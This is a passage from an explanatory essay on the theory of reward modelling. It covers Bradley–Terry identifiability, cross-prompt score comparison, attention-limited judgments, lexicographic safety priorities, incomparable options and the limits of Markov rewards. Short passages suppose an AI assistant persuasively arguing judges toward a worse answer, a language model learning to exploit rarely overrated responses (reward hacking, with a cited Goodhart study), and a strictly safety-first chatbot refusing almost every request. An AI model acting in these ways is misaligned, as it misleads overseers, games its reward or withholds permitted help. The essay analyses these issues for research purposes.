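r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y) = r₁(x, z) − r₂(x, z).

So r₁ and r₂ differ by the same amount at y as at z, and at every other response that a chain of comparisons links to them. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, states this condition as a requirement that the graph of comparisons be connected. But no chain leads from one prompt to another, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant b(x):

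r₁(x, y) = r₂(x, y) + b(x).

We can now compare gaps, but we still can't say whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to a different prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strong preferences are, makes the same point about subject areas. If annotators never compare answers across two areas, we have no basis for comparing scores between those areas.

The unit is arbitrary too if we don't know how consistent the annotators are. Let β measure their consistency, so that the log-odds equal β × [r(x, y) − r(x, z)]. Doubling β and halving every score leaves the choice frequencies unchanged. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave out the noise level for this reason.

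Annotators who make mistakes can supply more information than annotators who don't. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Noiseless comparisons give only the order of the options, but Bradley–Terry annotators err more often when two options are close in value, so their error rates also indicate how far apart the options are.

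### The logistic assumption

The sizes of those gaps depend on the formula that converts frequencies into gaps. Suppose 73.1% of people prefer P to Q, and 99% prefer R to S. The Bradley–Terry formula, which is logistic, gives gaps of 1 and 4.6. L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model, which assumes normally distributed errors, gives gaps of 0.62 and 2.33. The larger gap is 4.6 times the smaller one under the first formula and 3.8 times under the second, although both match the two frequencies exactly.

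*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model of uncertain quality, but only by adding specific assumptions about the probability distributions. Some kinds of annotator error contain no information about how much better one answer is than another. If annotators pick the worse answer 10% of the time for every pair, we can learn only the order of the answers from their choices.

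In principle, we can test the formula. If 73.1% of people prefer P to Q and 73.1% prefer Q to R, the logistic formula predicts that 88.1% prefer P to R, and the normal one predicts 89.1%. Distinguishing these predictions would take roughly 4,000 independent judgments of that one pair. But *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that preference datasets typically contain a single comparison of each pair. We could also drop the formula and assume only that larger score differences produce larger preference frequencies. With enough responses, this would still determine the ratios of those differences, but it would require accurate frequencies for many pairs.

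Whitfill and Slocum asked about the gaps directly. Their five annotators gave over 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. The payments clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, with thinner tails, which the paper takes as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This evidence seems weak, because the logistic assumption is about how judgments of a single pair vary, and the payments come from many different pairs. A model trained on the payments also predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, but some of that advantage is expected because only the first model was trained on payments.

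### Rewards that rank all policies alike

A developer uses reward scores to choose among policies. For a language model, a policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response y to each prompt x. Its value under a reward r is the expected reward, added up over all prompts:

u(π) = the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all x and y.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that two rewards r₁ and r₂ rank all policies alike if and only if there is a positive number a and a function b of the prompt such that

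r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x) for all x and y.

One direction of the proof is short. If the equation holds, then u₁(π) = a × u₂(π) + B, where B is the sum of b(x) over all prompts. B is the same for every policy because each policy's probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. Since a is positive, u₁ and u₂ give the same ranking of policies.

For the other direction, suppose r₁ and r₂ rank all policies alike.

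1. Policies that tie under u₂ must also tie under u₁, and a higher u₂ always goes with a higher u₁. So u₁(π) = f(u₂(π)) for some increasing function f.
2. Take two policies with u₂ values s and t, and mix their probabilities in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. Both u₁ and u₂ of the mixture are averages in the same proportions, so f(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λf(s) + (1 − λ)f(t). An increasing function with this property is a straight line, so u₁(π) = a × u₂(π) + B with a > 0.
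3. Let d(x, y) = r₁(x, y) − a × r₂(x, y). By step 2, the expected total of d is B for every policy.
4. Take two policies that always give the same responses, except that on one prompt x the first gives y and the second gives z. Their totals are equal, so d(x, y) = d(x, z). Therefore d depends only on the prompt, and we can call it b(x).

The constant b can vary between prompts, but the unit a must be the same for all of them. If one model is better on some prompts and worse on others, we have to weigh the gains against the losses, and this requires a common unit.

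Rankings of answers to the same prompt can't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another. Suppose model A gives a better answer to a medical question and model B writes a better poem. Two developers rank the answers to each prompt in the same way, but one cares more about the medical answer and prefers model A, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model B. An algorithm that uses only their rankings must choose the same model for both, so it will be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from rankings alone. They also observed such trade-offs in a training run, where the average loss fell but 27% of the 100 test examples they followed ended with a higher loss than they started with.

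Under partial identifiability, even unlimited data fit several different reward functions. Skalse and colleagues treat the data as sufficient for a given use, despite this ambiguity, if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result in that use.

Bradley–Terry data pass this test for ranking policies if annotators are equally consistent on every prompt, because the data then leave open exactly the changes that the theorem allows. They fail if consistency varies between prompts. Suppose model A's answer is better by 2 on one prompt and model B's is better by 3 on another, so B is better overall. If the consistency β is 1 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, a reward model that assumes β = 1 throughout will learn gaps of 2 and 1.5 and rank A higher.

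For agents that act in an environment, a reward can pass the test in training and fail it after deployment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 6 have the same average as rewards of 10 and 0, so a demonstrator would make the same choices under either pair. But if X occurs 90% of the time in the new environment, the action is worth 4.2 under the first pair and 9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity in a data source can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently.

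### Which uses are meaningful?

We can sort the common uses of reward scores by whether their results change when we add a constant to every score for one prompt, or when we change the unit for all prompts together. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) classifies several of these uses by the effect of the constant, and the same reasoning extends to the others.

| Use | Add a constant for one prompt | Change the unit | Meaningful? |
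| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the best of several responses to one prompt | no effect | no effect | yes, even for ordinal scores |
| Compare two models' average reward on the same prompts | cancels out | no effect | yes, if all prompts share a unit |
| Keep the highest-scoring responses across prompts | changes the result | no effect | no |
| Accept every response above a fixed score | changes the result | changes the result | no |
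| Average two reward models to rank responses to one prompt | no effect | changes the result if only one model's unit changes | only if the units match |
| Use the lower of two reward models' scores | changes the result | changes the result if only one model's unit changes | no |

When reward models are combined, rescaling or shifting one model's scores can change which response wins. Suppose one model gives responses A and B the scores 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 3. The averages are 2 and 2.5, so B wins. If we multiply the first model's scores by 3, the averages become 5 and 4.5, and A wins. A cautious developer might instead use the lower of each response's two scores, which is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. But adding 5 to both of the second model's scores makes the lower scores 3 and 2, and A wins.

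Selecting training data raises the same problem on a larger scale. In rejection sampling, a developer generates several responses to each prompt, scores them, and trains the language model further on the best. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two ways to select the best responses, using these scores as an example.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
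| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

We can take the best response to each prompt or the five best responses overall. The five best overall have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and they include two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5.

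Adding 0.3 to every score for prompt 5 changes none of the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so no amount of comparison data could favour the old scores over the new ones. The best response to each prompt also stays the same. But prompt 5's scores are now 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, so the best five responses overall include two to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1.

In practice, the prompt-level part of a score can still be useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they selected the 30% of all responses with the highest scores. The selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt and repeated the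 selection. The subtraction preserves every ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33. The two largest drops came from models trained only on pairwise comparisons, so the raw scores of these models contained information about which prompts had better responses.

This is possible because a network scores every prompt with the same weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's components, comparisons within prompts may be enough to determine all the weights, which then imply comparisons across prompts. No person made these cross-prompt comparisons. They depend on the network's design and may be right on some data and wrong on others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a reward threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35% in the other half, but 46 to 60% in the successor dataset HelpSteer2,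 for five of the six models.

Developers who need to compare responses across prompts can collect ratings that make this possible. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. Among the larger models, those trained without this target ranked responses within prompts slightly better, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%, but the responses they selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average. But the ratings are ordinal, so averaging them assumes that the steps from 0 to 4 are equal. Better selection also has not been shown to produce a better language model. In a preliminary test, the researchers found no clear difference between language models trained on responses selected by raw reward and those trained on responses selected after subtracting each prompt's average reward.

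### Choice and considered value

Even scores that represent people's choices well may not reflect what people would value after careful thought. A difference that everyone notices produces a large gap in the scores even if it matters little. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, an obvious spelling mistake can produce the same gap as dangerous medical advice.

For agents, it is also unclear which quantity people judge when they compare two clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, even though the scrape lowers its total reward. They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.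 In their experiment with a simple simulated world, regret predicted human preferences better than total reward did. A method can therefore infer different rewards from the same choices, depending on which quantity it assumes people judge. The two assumptions agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of a task with no randomness, which roughly describes two complete answers to one prompt.

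Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the difference between choice and considered value in a comparison of two answers. Let Δ be the difference in value that a person would see after taking in all the relevant information. The log-odds of choosing the first answer are

η + β × Δ.

The number β, which can't be negative, measures how much attention the person gives to the difference. The default η includes everything else that favours one answer, such as its position on the screen or its format. The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of the information it requires. In that theory, β is 1 divided by the cost of information. The exact derivation holds only under special conditions, so Xing treats the formula as a simplified model.

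Suppose 55% of people choose answer A over answer B, which makes the log-odds about 0.2. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value difference Δ | Attention β | Default η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is slightly better | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but this is hard to see | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B is much better, but A looks better | −4 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

Xing proves that the same ambiguity affects any set of comparisons. Choose any values v for the answers and any attention levels for the pairs. If the observed log-odds for answers i and j are ℓ, set the default for that pair to

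η = ℓ − β × (v(i) − v(j)).

The model then gives exactly ℓ for every pair. More comparisons of the same kind would only improve our estimate of ℓ, and a larger network wouldn't remove the ambiguity. We can't separate value, attention and defaults without further assumptions or another kind of data.

The scale type of the scores as measures of value therefore depends on what we assume about attention. If there are no defaults and attention is the same for every pair, the comparisons fix value differences within a prompt up to a common unit. If there are no defaults but attention varies from pair to pair, any values that agree with the majorities can fit the log-odds if we set β = ℓ / (v(i) − v(j)) for each pair. The scores are then only ordinal, and an even split does not determine which of the two responses has the higher value. If both defaults and attention can vary freely, the comparisons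 do not constrain the values at all.

A good fit doesn't rule out defaults either. If people consistently prefer familiar formats, each answer i may get a bonus b(i), so the default for a pair of answers i and j is b(i) − b(j). Bradley–Terry scores then fit perfectly, but they equal β × v(i) + b(i). The scores also pass Xing's test, which looks for cycles in the comparisons to detect some kinds of uneven attention.

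### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are close in value, or because the difference is large but hard to see. For example, one of two fluent legal summaries may omit an exception that reverses the advice, and people with two minutes to read them may choose almost at random. In either case, a Bradley–Terry reward model will learn to give the two answers about the same score.

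Under a Bradley–Terry model, one more comparison normally gives the most information about the gap between two answers when choices are evenly split. But if attention is zero and there is no default, each choice is a coin toss and contains no information about value. At low levels of attention, the information per choice is proportional to β². Suppose one answer is better by 1, we don't know which, and there is no default. Xing's bound implies that identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 choices if β is 1 and at least 325 if β is 0.1. A developer who requests extra labels wherever annotators disagree may therefore spend most of the budget on choices that contain very little information.

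Asking people how much they would pay helps give scores a common unit, because a dollar is worth the same on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices. The payments were hypothetical, however. Payments can also show that people value a visible difference more or less than a spelling mistake, but a person who misses the omitted exception won't offer to pay for it.

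Response times might help separate close comparisons from hidden ones. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), whereas the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

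It is unclear how far this carries over to written answers. Someone who misses a hidden flaw may choose quickly and confidently, so a fast response need not mean a large difference in value. Gaze is also hard to interpret. Each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, but people may look longer at an option they have already begun to favour.

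Better-informed judges address the problem more directly. Scalable oversight research studies how to help people evaluate AI outputs they could not judge well alone, for example by having AI systems point out flaws or debate each other. In Xing's model, such help is useful to the extent that it raises β on the comparisons that matter.

It could also resolve some of the ambiguity. Suppose judges compare the same two answers twice, first with attention β₁ and then, after receiving help, with a higher attention β₂. If the default stays the same, it cancels when we subtract the first log-odds from the second, which leaves (β₂ − β₁) × Δ. This has the same sign as Δ, so the choices shift toward the better answer. For example, if 60% of judges prefer a fluent but inaccurate answer at first, and only 30% do after reading a fact-check, the log-odds fall by about 1.25, and we can conclude that the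 accurate answer is better. If the split doesn't change, the answers may be close in quality, or the help may not have revealed the difference.

This inference is valid only if the help changes attention and nothing else. An AI assistant that argues persuasively for the worse answer would change the default instead, and we could not tell that apart from a real difference in value using choice frequencies alone.

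## Which kinds of value can no single score capture?

No single score can faithfully represent some preferences, even when they belong to one person and aren't circular. The person may give one value strict priority over another, find two options impossible to compare, or fail to notice small differences. They may also judge a whole course of action by a criterion that no sum of step-by-step rewards can reproduce. In each case, a structure richer than the number line can represent the preferences.

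### Strict priority

Suppose a person ranks responses by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties. This order is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. As we saw, no single score can represent it if safety and helpfulness can be any real numbers, because each safety level would need its own fraction and there are more real numbers than fractions.

Rating scales avoid the problem because they have only finitely many levels. If annotators rate safety and helpfulness from 0 to 9, the score

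f = 10 × safety + helpfulness

is faithful. One extra point of safety adds 10, and helpfulness can change the total by at most 9.

The weights grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Each weight must be more than nine times the sum of the weights below it, so four criteria might get 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. A cleverer formula wouldn't help much, because k criteria with ten levels each have 10ᵏ combinations, and a faithful score needs a different value for each. A 16-bit reward has 65,536 values, enough for four criteria but not for five. Large weights also magnify errors. If a network's estimate of the top criterion is off by 0.01 of a level, the total changes by 10, more than the lowest criterion can contribute.

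Even on ten-level scales, the score can fail to put safety first when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one response is certain to have safety 1 and helpfulness 5, which scores 15, while another has helpfulness 6 but a 1% chance of safety 0 instead of 1. The second response scores 16 with probability 0.99 and 6 with probability 0.01, for an average of 15.9. The average therefore favours the second response, although a person who puts safety first would reject it. Raising the weight on safety from 10 to 101 reverses the ranking, with averages of 106 for the first response and 105.99 for the second. But if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the second response averages about 106.9 and ranks higher again. For any weight we choose, the riskier response will have the higher average if the risk is small enough.

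*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) turns this attitude into an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, any gamble with some chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe gamble. This contradicts the continuity axiom behind expected utility. Suppose P and Q are safe gambles, P is better than Q, and X is the unsafe outcome. Continuity requires some mixture of P and X to be as good as Q. But any mixture with a chance of X is worse than Q, and the only mixture without one is P itself, which is better than Q.

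A function that scores gambles without averaging doesn't work either. Under Safety First, the person compares gambles by their probability of safety and then, if those are equal, by their expected utility given safety. Both quantities vary continuously, so the gambles are ordered in the same way as the earlier pairs of real numbers, which no single score can represent.

Two numbers are enough, however. Hausner's theorem for preferences without continuity gives each outcome a vector of utilities, which we average and compare lexicographically. Under Safety First, a safe outcome with helpfulness h gets the vector (0, h) and an unsafe one gets (−1, 0). The certain response above gets (0, 5), and the gamble gets 0.99 × (0, 6) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (−0.01, 5.94). Since 0 is greater than −0.01, the certain response ranks higher, as it would against a gamble with any other nonzero chance of an unsafe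 outcome.

The uniqueness part of Hausner's theorem allows us to change the zero and unit of either component, and to add any multiple of the first component to the second, without changing the preferences represented. If we add 100 times the first component, the certain response stays at (0, 5) but the gamble becomes (−0.01, 4.94), so the gamble no longer has the higher second component. Comparing second components is therefore meaningful only between gambles that are equally safe.

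Instead of giving safety strict priority, developers often subtract a penalty proportional to risk, or set a limit on risk and maximise performance within it. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the three approaches for an agent that has to get past a dangerous area. A penalty or a limit above zero can lead the agent to take a short cut through the area, while strict priority makes it go round. A limit can also make the best policy depend on where the agent starts, or require the agent to choose at random, neither of which happens with strict priority.

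But few real decisions suit strict priority. Almost any two responses differ slightly in their chance of causing harm, so a chatbot that always put avoiding harm first would hardly ever choose between them based on helpfulness. It would probably refuse any request for which refusing was even slightly safer. As Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge, lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when nobody would trade one goal for the other, which may be uncommon.

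### Options that a person cannot compare

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may not prefer either option to the other. To test whether this is because the two are equally good, we can improve one slightly, for example by adding a small relocation grant to the offer abroad. If the original options were equally good, the person should now prefer to emigrate. If the person still has no preference, the original options were not equally good.

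A faithful score cannot produce this pattern. Call the offer E, the improved offer E⁺, and staying S. The person prefers neither E nor S to the other, so a faithful score must have f(E) = f(S). The person prefers E⁺ to E, so f(E⁺) > f(E). Therefore f(E⁺) > f(S), which means the person should prefer E⁺ to S, but they do not.

*Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a post about a chapter by the philosopher Ruth Chang, distinguishes incommensurable values from incomparable options, which are easy to confuse. Two values are incommensurable if no single scale measures both. Two options are incomparable in some respect if neither is better in that respect and they are not equally good. Justice and mercy may be incommensurable, for example, but we can still compare particular instances of them. A state's policy of proportional punishment contributes more to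 its political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision to let a driver off.

So having many values, even incommensurable ones, rules out a single score only if some options remain unranked. Chang argues that such options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. This may describe hard choices better, but a single score still can't represent them, because the proof above uses only the fact that the person prefers neither option.

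The post recommends asking annotators which response is better for humanity overall, instead of training separate reward models for helpfulness and harmfulness and combining their outputs. This avoids fixing an exchange rate between the two values in advance. But annotators who must always pick one response can't report that they find two responses incomparable. They might split evenly between S and E, and between S and E⁺, while nearly all of them choose E⁺ over E. Bradley–Terry scores can't match all three results, and fitting them would hide that annotators found S incomparable to the other two.

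Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and they conclude that a utility function can at best approximate human preferences. Among the alternatives they suggest are utilities with several components. One general version uses a set of utility functions that must all agree:

a ≽ b if and only if u(a) ≥ u(b) for every u in the set.

If the functions rank two options in opposite orders, neither option is at least as good as the other. Suppose our potential emigrant rates each option's security and freedom from 0 to 10 and is sure only that neither matters more than twice as much as the other. Then two functions are enough, one that gives security twice the weight of freedom and one that gives freedom twice the weight of security. If both rank two options in the same order, so does every weighting between them.

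| Option | Security | Freedom | 2 × security + freedom | Security + 2 × freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emigrate | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Emigrate, better offer | 9 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Emigrate, best offer | 10 | 2 | 22 | 14 |
| Stay | 3 | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Stay, slightly more freedom | 3 | 8 | 14 | 19 |
| Move to a third country | 4 | 3 | 11 | 10 |

The functions rank emigrating and staying in different orders, and improving the offer doesn't change that. But each ranks the better offer above the original one, and ranks emigrating above moving to the third country, even though the third country has slightly more freedom. The person can therefore make some trade-offs between security and freedom, but not all of them.

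A representation of this kind always exists if ≽ is transitive and every item is at least as good as itself. For each item c, define a function u_c that scores an item 1 if it is at least as good as c, and 0 otherwise. If a ≽ b, then a ≽ c whenever b ≽ c, by transitivity, so every function scores a at least as high as b. Conversely, suppose every function scores a at least as high as b. Since b ≽ b, u_b(b) = 1, so u_b(a) = 1, which means a ≽ b. This construction uses one function per item, so a developer would look for a smaller set like the one in the table.

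One objection to letting an AI system have incomplete preferences too is that it would be easy to exploit. If it holds the better offer, it may swap it for staying, since it prefers neither, and then swap staying for the original offer, ending up with something clearly worse than it started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour Thornley and Petersen's reply that the agent can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. This works, but the agent's choices then depend on its past offers, so a reward that depends only on the latest step can't express them.

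### Differences too small to notice

A person may also fail the small-improvement test simply because the improvement is too small to notice. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, pointed out that people can't perceive every difference in utility, so they can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. In Luce's example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person can't tell neighbouring cups apart, so a faithful score must give neighbours the same number. All 401 cups then get the same number, although the person prefers the first to the last.

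Luce's semiorders describe preferences like these. Scott and Suppes simplified the axioms as follows, where x ≻ y now means that x is noticeably better than y:

- nothing is noticeably better than itself;
- if x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y;
- if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then for any other item w, x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

To give any finite semiorder a score in which "noticeably better" means "higher by more than 1", Scott and Suppes assign the numbers from the bottom up. They first put the items in order, using indirect evidence to separate items that look alike. For example, if x and y look alike but only x is noticeably better than some third item, x goes above y. (Items that no such evidence separates share a score.) The lowest item gets 0. Each later item then gets a number that is

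- higher than every score so far;
- more than 1 above every item that it noticeably beats;
- less than 1 above every earlier item that it doesn't noticeably beat.

The axioms ensure that such a number exists. Suppose we have four drafts of a letter, each noticeably better than the draft two places below it but not noticeably better than the one just below. The lowest gets 0. The next needs a number between 0 and 1, say 0.5. The third must be more than 1 above the lowest and less than 1 above the second, so it lies between 1 and 1.5, say at 1.25. The fourth likewise lies between 1.5 and 2.25, say at 2.

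A semiorder needs only one number per item, so a reward model could represent such preferences faithfully if developers treated small differences between its scores as ties.

A threshold can also explain the results of the small-improvement test. Suppose the original offer scores 0, staying scores 0.7 and the improved offer scores 1.4. A person might notice the difference of 1.4 between the two offers, but not the difference of 0.7 between either offer and staying. The same three answers could come from a person with two conflicting values or from a person with a single scale who can't detect small differences on it.

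Further questions can distinguish the two. If we improve the offer twice, and the person notices each improvement, the best offer must score more than 2 above the original, and staying can't score within 1 of both. So if the person still can't choose between staying and any of the three offers, as in the table, no score with a fixed margin fits.

We could let the margin vary by giving each option an interval instead of a number, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest. One option is then better than another if its whole interval lies higher. A long enough interval for staying would overlap all three offers. But intervals can't represent the preferences in the table when both options are improved. The better offer beats the original offer, and staying with slightly more freedom beats staying as things are. Yet the better offer doesn't beat staying as things are, and staying with slightly more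 freedom doesn't beat the original offer. This violates the second semiorder axiom, which preferences represented by intervals must also satisfy. Representing these preferences takes more than one utility function.

We can also model limited discrimination by assuming that people make random errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the better of two neighbouring cups of coffee slightly more than half the time, so with enough judgments we could detect any difference, however small. Under a strict threshold, they would split evenly however many judgments we collected. We can't distinguish these possibilities using preference datasets with one comparison per pair.

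### Preferences over whole courses of action

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which tasks a Markov reward can express. Such a reward is given at each step and depends only on the current state and action. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies. The full ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Making only the desired policy come out best is much easier. If that policy is deterministic, the reward can be 0 for every action it would take and −1 for every other action.

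A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot capture the instruction "always go in the same direction" unless the state includes a record of earlier moves. Always going left and always going right should both be optimal under this instruction. But then both actions must be optimal in every state, so an agent that alternates between them does equally well.

Skalse and Abate first consider tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward. They prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking of policies only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. For example, a parent might want a robot to help two children with their homework, and judge it by how much help the worse-off child can expect.

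| Policy | Expected help for child 1 | Expected help for child 2 | Worse-off child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always help child 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always help child 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each evening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The parent considers the first two policies equally bad and prefers the coin toss. If a single reward function assigns r₁ to an evening with child 1 and r₂ to an evening with child 2, then r₁ must equal r₂ because the first two policies are equally bad. The coin toss has an expected reward equal to the average of r₁ and r₂, so no choice of these values can make it score higher than both of the other policies.

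Skalse and Abate apply the result to four common objectives and find that a single reward works only in special cases.

| How the person ranks policies | When a single reward can do the same |
| --- | --- |
| By the first objective, using later ones to break ties | Any two objectives that affect the ranking at all rank policies identically or in exactly opposite ways |
| By the objective on which the policy does worst | One objective is the lowest for every policy |
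| By how many objectives reach a set threshold | No threshold separates some policies from others |
| By the first objective up to a required level, and then by the second | The two objectives rank policies identically, every policy meets the requirement, or no policy exceeds it |

Risk-sensitive tasks are the second class. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000,000. Economists explain this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows, such as the square root. We can't do the same with the total of step-by-step rewards, because the reward for an event would then depend on how much the agent had already collected. If utility were the square root of the total, the first unit of reward would add 1 to utility and the second only 0.41.

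Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for discount factors of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all those used in practice. If two step-by-step rewards rank all possible histories alike, their totals can differ only in zero and unit. The ranking alone therefore fixes an interval scale, much as trade-offs did for additive scores. The proof relies on an agent being able to combine two events over time to get any total between that of repeating only the first and that of repeating only the second. If a known environment makes many of these histories impossible, a suitable reward may exist, but it would generally not work in a different environment.

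The third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Suppose a person wants a robot to collect parcels but always to be able to get back indoors. In one house the front door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. One policy is to stay in the hall, and another is to go out, collect a parcel and wait beside it. Each policy produces the same states and actions in both houses, so any ordinary reward gives it the same total in both. But the person prefers the robot to go out in the first house and stay in the second, so no single reward works for both houses, although we could write a different one for each.

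This limitation matters because developers want agents that work in places nobody has described in advance. Skalse and Abate point out that writing a reward for each environment requires working out every state from which the agent could still return. They sketch an alternative in which the agent also learns how easily it could return from each state, and the reward for its main task falls to zero wherever it could not return. Researchers already have algorithms for many tasks with several objectives, including tasks with strict priorities and constraints. So an agent may be able to learn a task that a standard reward can't express if the developer changes the algorithm as well as the reward.

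### Is an approximate score good enough?

A developer might accept all this and reply that an approximate score is good enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that people are often willing to trade off their values within a particular task. Whether an approximate score is good enough depends on where its errors are and how hard we optimise it.

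Suppose first that a person does assign a value u to every option, and that the score f is never wrong by more than ε. If we pick the option with the highest score, we lose at most 2ε. Let a be the option we pick and b the best one. Then

u(b) ≤ f(b) + ε ≤ f(a) + ε ≤ u(a) + 2ε.

The same bound applies to policies, since averaging doesn't increase the largest possible error. The loss can't exceed 2ε however strong the optimisation is, but this guarantee depends on the error limit holding for every option.

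No single score can represent a strict priority of safety over helpfulness, but a weighted sum can limit the extra risk. If helpfulness varies by at most 9 points and safety has weight W, a riskier response scores higher only when its gain in helpfulness exceeds W times the extra risk, so the extra risk per response never exceeds 9/W. With W = 10, the limit is 90 percentage points. With W = 9,000,000, it is one in a million, although an assistant that writes a billion responses could still produce as many as a thousand extra unsafe ones. Distinguishing ten levels of helpfulness at each of a million levels of risk would also take at least ten million distinct scores, far more than 16 bits can store.

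Any single reward that takes some account of helpfulness must sometimes sacrifice safety for it. Skalse and Abate use an earlier theorem about pairs of rewards to prove that no single reward can represent strict priority. By that theorem, a single reward that never ranks a policy above a safer one must either rank all policies equally or rank them exactly as safety does. Choosing suitable weights for an agent isn't simple either, because, as Skalse and Abate note, it requires knowing in advance how well the agent could do on each objective. They leave open how much one could lose in the worst case by approximating a strict-priority task with a single reward.

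The errors are milder when options are incomparable. A system that maximises any one of the utility functions that must agree will never choose an option that all the functions rank below another. But it will consistently favour one option over another where the person had no preference. An assistant that used only the first function in the table would advise everyone with these values to emigrate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such systems would steer people towards particular careers or ways of organising society before those people had formed a preference.

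Annotators can't detect differences below some threshold, but these differences can add up. A developer who accepts every update that annotators can't distinguish from the previous version could, after hundreds of updates, have a model that they can distinguish from the original. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would reveal the change.

Usually nobody can guarantee a limit on a learned reward model's error for every possible response. The error may be small only on average. Suppose the model overrates one response in a million by 100 points and scores the rest correctly. Its average error is 0.0001, and a random sample of a thousand responses would probably contain no errors. But a language model trained to get high rewards could learn to produce an overrated response every time.

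Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often optimisation has this effect. They trained agents on an imperfect reward in many small simulated environments and measured their performance on the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, true performance rose and then fell as the agents optimised the imperfect reward harder. The rewards were random and the environments simple, so the percentage doesn't tell us how often this would happen with language models.

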